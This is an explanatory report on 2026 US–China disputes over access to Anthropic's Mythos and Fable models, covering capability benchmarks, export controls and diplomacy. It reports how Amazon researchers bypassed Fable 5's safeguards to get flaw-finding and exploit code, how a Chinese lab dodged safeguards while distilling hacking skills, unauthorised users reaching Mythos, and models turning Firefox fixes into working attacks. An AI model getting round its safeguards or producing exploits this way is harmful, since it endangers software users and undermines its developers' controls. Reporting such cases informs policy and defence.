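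A bank in Shanghai can adopt post-quantum encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, just as it can install a patch for a shared library without having found the flaw. The standards are public, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "everyone else" could take the same steps they were taking, so Chinese users could benefit without access to an American model. Chinese media passed the advice on within a day. *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic find flaws in cryptographic systems, urge post-quantum migration") also carried a warning from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. He advised people to assume that any system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds, might be affected.

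But China is choosing its own post-quantum standards, and with those the bank is in a position closer to the power company's. Anthropic and OpenAI could reassure users of the American standards because they knew what the weaknesses were. They did not mention the 119 Chinese proposals in their statement. Some of these may rest on the same mathematics as the American standards and be equally safe, but Chinese designers cannot check this as long as the methods stay secret.

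In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Adam Segal (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed the coordination between the companies and the government and hoped they would repeat it with other breakthroughs. This must have looked less reassuring from Beijing. The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long American agencies, including the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, knew about the weaknesses before anyone else.

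American critics make much the same complaint about China's reporting rules, under which the government hears of flaws before the people those flaws endanger. But the Chinese rules are compulsory, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI cite no legal duty to report, and the American government did issue a public warning. Even so, a Chinese company deciding whether to let an American model examine its software would now have a clear example of Anthropic telling the American government about flaws first.

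Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the same discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". According to the Chinese report on their announcement, the Shanghai company MiniMax had disclosed that its newest internal model had found several previously unknown flaws in the design of cryptographic algorithms. The model had also turned attacks that had existed only in academic papers into ones that ran in seconds or minutes.

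## Why was Washington alarmed, and how far ahead were American models?

Officials at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, were alarmed by the exchange in Singapore even though Anthropic had refused. TelecomLive's summary of the Times report doesn't give their reasons. Vocolife's *Mythos AI*, a digest of a Times of India article, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but that fear applied to the model no matter who held it.

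On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Treasury also hurried to get the model for its own defence, Keegan reported. In June an American official disclosed that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If the council already knew of such results in the spring, it had reason to worry about Chinese intelligence getting the model.

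Some users got less dramatic results. The lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data, said Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities in it, three of which were false alarms. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a 12 May newsletter, reported this along with a warning from Google, which had found what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day.

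The failed request most likely alarmed Washington because the government had no part in the decision to refuse it. Anthropic's own policy kept Chinese users away from the model, and officials heard about the conversation only afterwards. Officials who thought Beijing had approved the request would also have concluded that China wanted the model badly enough to ask an American company for it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

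The administration was depending on a company it was fighting in court. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, while renegotiating its contract with Anthropic, the Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". The talks broke down, and Anthropic sued over the "supply chain risk" label that followed.

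Other parts of the government wanted Mythos Preview anyway. By 16 April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how federal agencies might use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The next day Dario Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides hoped to keep the Pentagon fight separate from Anthropic's dealings with everyone else. Two days later, news broke that the National Security Agency was using the model, even though the agency is part of the Department of War, which had blacklisted Anthropic.

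The two positions can be reconciled, because the Pentagon's quarrel was over limits on what American forces could do with Claude. An official could object to those limits and still want Anthropic to restrict Chinese access. But the quarrel made it awkward for the government to leave such decisions to Anthropic, which it had described to the courts and the public as a security risk.

### The distillation memo and the draft order

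The White House was also moving against the copying of American models. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo to federal agency heads on 23 April. He accused the copiers, mostly based in China, of hiding behind proxy accounts and jailbreaking models, or tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. He promised to share intelligence about these tactics with American AI companies and help them build defences, Axios reported. Kratsios also predicted that models built on copied answers would be less reliable than they seemed.

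The memo did not settle who should decide on access to a model like Mythos Preview. A draft executive order came closer, because it would have let the government examine powerful models before their release. The White House had denounced this kind of regulation for more than a year before spending about a month arguing over how to do it. By 12 May, according to press reports collected by Axios, the draft might not make testing mandatory, and officials disagreed about whether the testing should be overseen by the intelligence agencies or by the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. An intelligence agency would know more about hacking, but it would also have an interest in keeping some of the flaws it found secret for its own use.

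Geopolitechs pointed out that a compulsory review would slow American releases but not Chinese ones, which would give Washington a strong reason to press Beijing for similar checks.

By late June the government was controlling releases case by case. After its June export order, it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and gave the government information about the few partners who could use it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). In July ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quoted a description of these arrangements as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* (2026), a commentary by an academic, says the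 change came about because the administration discovered how powerful the newest models were.

### Estimates of the American lead

The refusal mattered more the longer China would need to build a model equivalent to Mythos. Estimates from spring 2026 mostly ranged from six months to a year, though they did not all measure the same gap.

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published the most detailed estimate of the American lead. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models.

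CAISI used a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. In this method, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. The five fields counted equally, so a model could not make up for weak hacking by solving many mathematics problems.

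On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The estimate in months comes from finding an earlier American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

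The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On those in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that were not public.

However, CAISI was comparing publicly released models, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview. A Chinese model eight months behind the products on sale in April was therefore probably further behind Mythos.

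Amodei told CNBC that Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, according to Geopolitechs. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the general gap at about six months. Both men were well informed, but their estimates were judgements with no published calculation behind them, and Amodei's range is wide enough to fit many outcomes. He was also campaigning for tighter chip controls, and a real but short lead is a good argument for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at about seven months, though it varied widely between models.

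Other comparisons made the gap look much smaller because they measured it in points. Stanford's AI Index gave the best American model a lead of only 2.7% in March. On LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the American lead was 27.7 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the comparisons. A small lead in points can still take months to close, and when nearly every good model passes a test, the best one can't score much higher than the rest.

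The Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* (24 April), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, based a forecast on the estimates. McGuire, who had worked at the National Security Council, put the American lead at seven months and credited export controls with helping to produce it. He argued that Chinese models would trail by years without American and allied technology. In his view, the United States had those seven months to strengthen its computer systems before China had comparable weapons. Delfineo's *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026), an investment newsletter's summary, adds that he thought tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 months or more. He wanted to end all exports of AI chips to China and to stop Chinese users from reaching American models remotely.

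The American lead can shrink quickly. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 had temporarily cut it from 18 months to six.

### Why the gap in hacking can be wider

The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests varied widely by task, so an average can be misleading. On one set of olympiad mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On 285 hard hacking puzzles, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the puzzles.

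The length of an attack is part of the reason. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 32 steps and that one failed step ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72% of its attempts, compared with 19% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Real attackers can retry a step or find another way round, so the effect is usually weaker, but small differences in reliability that don't show up on short benchmark questions still add up over a long task.

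The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the gap was larger in long attack simulations than in narrow hacking tasks. He thought that open-weight models could look strong and still generalise less well than the leading closed ones.

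Distillation may widen the difference. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers can collect millions of ordinary programming exchanges, but it would struggle to collect the best cybersecurity answers, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to few organisations and sent Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. A copy could therefore come close to the original at everyday coding and remain well behind at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described the results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 as support for the distillation allegations. The results also match what Kratsios' memo predicted. But a laboratory that had never copied Claude might show the same weakness if it had focused on coding and mathematics.

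A country's hacking strength also depends on skilled people, who can make up for a weaker model by choosing the targets and taking over when the model gets stuck. Dutch military intelligence had recently judged China to be "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive hacking, according to CSIS. The benchmarks measure only how far Chinese developers trailed, so Chinese hackers may have trailed by less or not at all.

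### Had a Chinese model caught up by December?

McGuire's seven months ran out in November 2026, counting from either the announcement of Mythos Preview or his article. CAISI's eight months, counted from the announcement, end in early December. In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year.

In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up enough that nobody could reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. He thought the same belief was behind a warning just issued by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners.

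The next big Chinese release showed that he was early. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest models with strong hacking skills. One of their tests was ExploitBench, in which Mythos Preview had gained full control on 21 of 41 browser flaws. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), leading American models did so 20 times in the joint test and Kimi K3 never did. On the benchmark's overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 got 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models.

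Kimi K3 did better at attacking the simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April and took it over three times. The institutes may not have run the two tests under identical conditions, but it seems that by July a Chinese model could sometimes carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network. Kimi K3 still could not turn a flaw in well-protected software into a complete attack.

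McGuire accepted that his deadline had not yet arrived. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), an interview from about the end of July, he estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in hacking and said that open-weight models at the level of Mythos were still to come. He also said that Kimi K3 was too large for an ordinary computer and had to run on advanced chips, nearly all made by American firms. A hacker could download it for free but would need expensive hardware to use it.

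The latest known measurement, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* of 16 October, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability, so hacking was again the harder field to catch up in. Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

An average lag of six to seven months doesn't show whether the best Chinese models had caught up with Mythos Preview by 16 October. Counting back that far gives mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and American models' hacking ability jumped that month. A Chinese model that matched the best American model of late March would be about as good as Opus 4.6, while one that matched the best of mid-April would be as good as Mythos Preview.

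Evidence from the end of October suggests that Chinese models had at least improved a great deal at writing exploits. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers gave such fixes to GLM 5.3, a newer Z.ai model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Writing an attack from a fix is easier than finding a zero-day, but in July Kimi K3 had failed to gain full control using any of the known flaws in ExploitBench.

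By 5 December, no published test had shown a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview at hacking. McGuire's forecast was therefore probably a little early, though its direction was right and it may be off by no more than a few months. Tang's forecast still had more than three weeks to run.

Public tests also cover only the models that companies choose to release. MiniMax had already described an internal model that found new flaws in cryptographic algorithms. In July, ChinaTalk's writers considered what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. One gave a 15% chance that the government would keep it secret inside laboratories and ministries, while another gave secrecy a 45% chance and considered it the most likely outcome. A secret Chinese model could surpass Mythos Preview without outsiders being able to measure it.

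### How much time a refusal can buy

By these estimates, refusing access in April 2026 could delay China's access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview by roughly seven or eight months, or perhaps somewhat longer. This assumes China had no secret equivalent and no other way to get the model. A Chinese company could also end the delay for everyone at once by publishing the weights of a comparable model. The Decoder reported that UK AISI called the danger from open models "persistent and irreversible".

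The American lead came from chips, money and research, not from the refusal. Supervised access for one organisation might have shortened it very little. Anthropic's policy of refusing all Chinese users protected more of the lead than this single refusal did.

Seven months is a short time to repair the world's software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI was already warning in July that defenders had less time to prepare. Almost seven months after the announcement, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Writing a patch did not always protect users either, because GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into attacks before users received the fixes.

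## Did Mythos reach China anyway?

No public evidence shows that anyone in China has used Mythos Preview or its restricted successor, Mythos 5. The question arises from two news reports that later articles often merge. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group was using Mythos Preview without permission. Nobody has publicly linked that group to China. In June Semafor reported that the White House suspected that a "China-linked group" had had access to Mythos. That group was probably a South Korean phone company to which Anthropic had knowingly given the model.

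### The unauthorised users in April

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced, two weeks earlier, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it also had screenshots and a live demonstration.

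A live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't show what the members did with the model at other times. The claim that they did not use it for cybersecurity comes from the same unnamed person.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity had spread further, but it did not confirm that the group had gained access. Fortune (2026) noted that the members still had access when Bloomberg's article came out. The security expert David Lindner told the magazine that he was not surprised the model had leaked so quickly. The members' names and countries are not public. Anthropic does not seem to have published the result of its investigation, so it is unclear when they lost access and what they kept.

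The group apparently became known because someone talked to a journalist. A Chinese intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet, so the lack of any report of Chinese use is weaker evidence against such use than it would be if Anthropic had caught the group itself.

### The "China-linked group"

The second story began on 13 June, the day after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He attributed the suspicion to one unnamed person and said it was unclear which group this was, how it had got access and how the White House had found out. The White House did not respond to him. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese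 access to Mythos in their conversations about the order.

Two days later the Washington Post published a fuller account, based on unnamed officials. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the Post reported that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, and then disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that the government had approved the original 111, but that Anthropic took several days to name the others.

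WIRED then identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Shortly after the early June expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

SK Telecom's own business in China is tiny, with about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven employees. Its parent, SK Group, has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom once held about 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom. It sold that stake in 2009 but still lists an investment of roughly $17 million in a joint venture the two companies formed in 2004. SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that the claims "lack verified facts" and that it has no ties to China, though the second statement is hard to reconcile with the joint venture.

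However, these are Korean investments in China, and none of them gives a Chinese company control of SK Telecom, so the carrier seems to have met Anthropic's ownership rule but failed a broader test that the White House applied later. If the parent's Chinese business was the problem, the same objection applied to SK hynix, a chip maker in the same group that received access in the same expansion. No official has publicly claimed that anyone in China used the model through SK Telecom.

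On 26 June, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the outlet's earlier report as one about partners "too closely linked to China", and added that this reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications provider. Semafor's source is therefore unlikely to have meant some other organisation. Many readers had understood the first report to mean that a Chinese group was inside the system, which would be a much greater worry than a partner with Chinese business ties.

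### A Chinese laboratory and Fable 5

The best-documented case of Chinese access to a model of this class involved Fable 5, the public version, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. People in China were using Fable 5 within days of its release, despite the regional ban.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described an attempt by Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities. Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's employees gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

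This happened shortly before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, which Epoch AI's researchers later used to turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks. Anthropic doesn't show how much the copied answers contributed to GLM 5.3's skill. But it has found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. A laboratory without access to Mythos could therefore get closer to its abilities by copying weaker models.

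Anthropic detected no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That is plausible for Mythos because few organisations could use it, but outsiders have only the company's account of its own monitoring.

### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

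On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Dario Amodei then had several tense calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But according to IAPP, officials told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

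Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters could therefore no longer use either model without a licence.

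The order could also cover requests that no foreigner had typed directly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might break the rules if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's work to one of the models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

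The shutdown affected many people with no connection to China. Chatham House points out that the order barred cyber defenders working for America's international partners. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and French politicians cited the episode as a reason for Europe to build its own AI. By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

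The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

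On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 in all the countries it supports. It restored access to Mythos 5 only for the American institutions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, provide computing power to test them, and report significant jailbreaks to it. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

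### Why the government acted

News reports gave three explanations for the order: the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, Jassy's warning, and suspected Chinese access. The first two are the same explanation, because the government learned of the bypass from Jassy's warning.

The bypass was a weak technical reason for cutting off access worldwide. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a Chinese hacker could already get the same help from a Chinese model.

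Anthropic had reason to play down the finding. Its first statement mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code. But Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading the White House's report on the bypass. Anthropic had shared the report with her, but she said the company was not paying her. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence.

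The bypass was a weak reason, but it may still have been the government's real one. Officials thought they had proof of a serious problem and that Amodei would not deal with it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. That account is compatible with Anthropic's public position at the time, that the bypass was too narrow to justify a recall. The company later fixed the bypass as part of the settlement, which also suggests that it mattered to the government.

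Amazon's motives are less clear. It is Anthropic's largest investor, having put in about $13 billion, and it sells Claude through its cloud, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy may simply have been responding to that request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

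The evidence that China played a part comes from the order and from the unnamed officials. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the order, reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. But one of the regulations he relied on applies only where such a risk exists, so he had to cite that risk whether or not officials knew of a particular case. The wording is therefore poor evidence that anyone in China had already used Mythos.

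The Post gives a more informative account, in which the administration began to consider export controls when Anthropic was slow to name its extra partners, and Amazon's finding was the final reason to act. Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is Amazon's executive chairman, and this version makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. The officials who spoke to the Post also had an interest in showing that they had not shut down a popular product over a minor bypass. Still, WIRED separately reported that SK Telecom lost its access at the White House's request before the order.

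That history also helps explain Anthropic's denial, which covered only its conversations about the bypass and the export controls. The White House had asked the company to cut off SK Telecom some days earlier, in a separate exchange. The denial can be accurate even if worries about China had already made officials less willing to trust Anthropic.

Some retellings combined the two concerns. Fortune summarised Semafor as reporting that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass Amazon found. Albergotti's article, as updated on the evening of 13 June, links the suspicion to Mythos but does not report that any Chinese group used the bypass.

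Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served under Trump, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent two months advertising how dangerous its model was. He wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you describe your product as a munition.

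Most likely, the bypass triggered the order and the dispute over partners made officials more willing to issue it. Suspected Chinese access was at most a contributing cause, because an order aimed mainly at China would hardly have needed to shut out Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's foreign staff.

### A company's refusal and a government's order

By June, both Anthropic and the US government had tried to control who could use models like Mythos. Their methods differed in strictness and in other ways.

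| | Anthropic's refusal of China | The June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary, after talks involving the White House |
| Legal basis | Anthropic's contract terms and its freedom to choose customers | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations |
| Who lost access | People in China, and Chinese-controlled companies anywhere | All foreign nationals by law, and every customer in practice |
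| Penalty for a breach | Loss of the account | Criminal and civil penalties |
| How to challenge it | Persuade Anthropic to make an exception | Negotiate with the government or sue it |

The two tests treat some people in opposite ways. Anthropic's rules ignore nationality, so they allow a Chinese citizen at a Singaporean-owned company to use Fable 5. The order barred that person, and also a Chinese-born researcher at an American laboratory who had not become a US citizen. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and return to China, which would have helped the country the order was meant to hold back.

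The order changed almost nothing for someone in Beijing, because Anthropic already excluded them, but it gave the exclusion the force of law. A company can drop its own rule if it is losing too much revenue, whereas a company under an export order needs the government's permission. This made no difference in April, because Anthropic wanted to refuse access. It would matter if a company wanted to sell to China and the US government objected.

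Anthropic's right to refuse the Chinese think tank was fairly secure, since it had no contract with it and its published terms excluded China. The government's authority was much less secure. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used this power before. The other is the regulation on military intelligence users.

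The main difficulty is that Anthropic's customers use the model remotely and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as not being an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the department had not withdrawn them when it wrote to Anthropic. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

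Mayer Brown also thought it unprecedented to use the military intelligence rule against every foreigner, since the regulations tie it to particular countries. The law firm accepted that what the models could reportedly do gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. An order limited to China and Russia would have fitted that basis much better, but it would still have had to overcome the objection about remote access.

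Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that had been using Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, and no ruling on the legal questions is publicly known. Negotiation worked much faster than the courts, but Anthropic had to make concessions to get its product back. SK Telecom had even less protection because it lost access when Anthropic agreed to a White House request, which left no formal government order to contest.

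That case makes the two methods hard to tell apart. Anthropic formally made the decision, but it would have struggled to defy the White House while seeking approval for other partners. The same pressure could make a future refusal of China look like a company's choice when the government had effectively made it.

### The rules in December 2026

No US export order specific to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 is known to be in force. Foreign access to Fable 5 depends mainly on Anthropic's own rules about where customers are located and who owns them. Mythos 5 is still limited to organisations that Anthropic selects, and after June the company coordinated with the US government on expanding access.

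The government's role in model releases is mostly based on agreement. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for companies to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Anthropic's promises of early access and joint testing are also voluntary, though the company made them while getting an export ban lifted. The Commerce Department could also send another letter like the one it sent in June, since no court is known to have ruled that it lacks the authority.

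In November the department issued a general rule on remote access, but it covers hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The department uses "super intelligence" here to mean advanced AI chips and servers, not a model's abilities.

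The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where officials see a risk of diversion.

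Anthropic's ownership rule therefore bars a Chinese-owned software company in Singapore from using Fable 5. If the company wants to train its own equivalent on a large number of American chips in a Malaysian data centre, those chips need a licence from the US government.

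## What part did Mythos play in the Trump–Xi talks?

Alarm about Claude Mythos Preview probably helped bring AI back into official US–China talks in the spring of 2026. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal in Singapore had the same effect. By the time the New York Times reported the refusal, the US government had announced that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

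### The Geneva dialogue of May 2024

Before 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. Geopolitechs reports that the Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Many on the American side were dissatisfied. Some complained privately that Beijing had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks never seriously dealt with the dangers of the most advanced models.

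Those complaints come from one side. Chinese officials had good reason to bring up American chip controls and to send people who could argue about them. The controls were already limiting what Chinese companies could build, while many of the dangers that worried the Americans were still hypothetical in 2024.

No second round followed, and neither government seems to have made further safety talks a priority. A few months after the first round, the United States organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Trump's administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue after he returned to office in January 2025, though some people had expected it to. Its AI negotiations with China over the next year were mostly about chips and computing power.

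### From the announcement to the summit

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about it |
| April, exact date unknown | A Chinese think tank's representative asks Anthropic for access in Singapore, and Anthropic refuses |
| 24 April | A US Treasury official tells the media that AI will be on the summit's agenda |
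| By 7 May | The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are considering official AI talks |
| About 11 May | The New York Times reports the refusal |
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |

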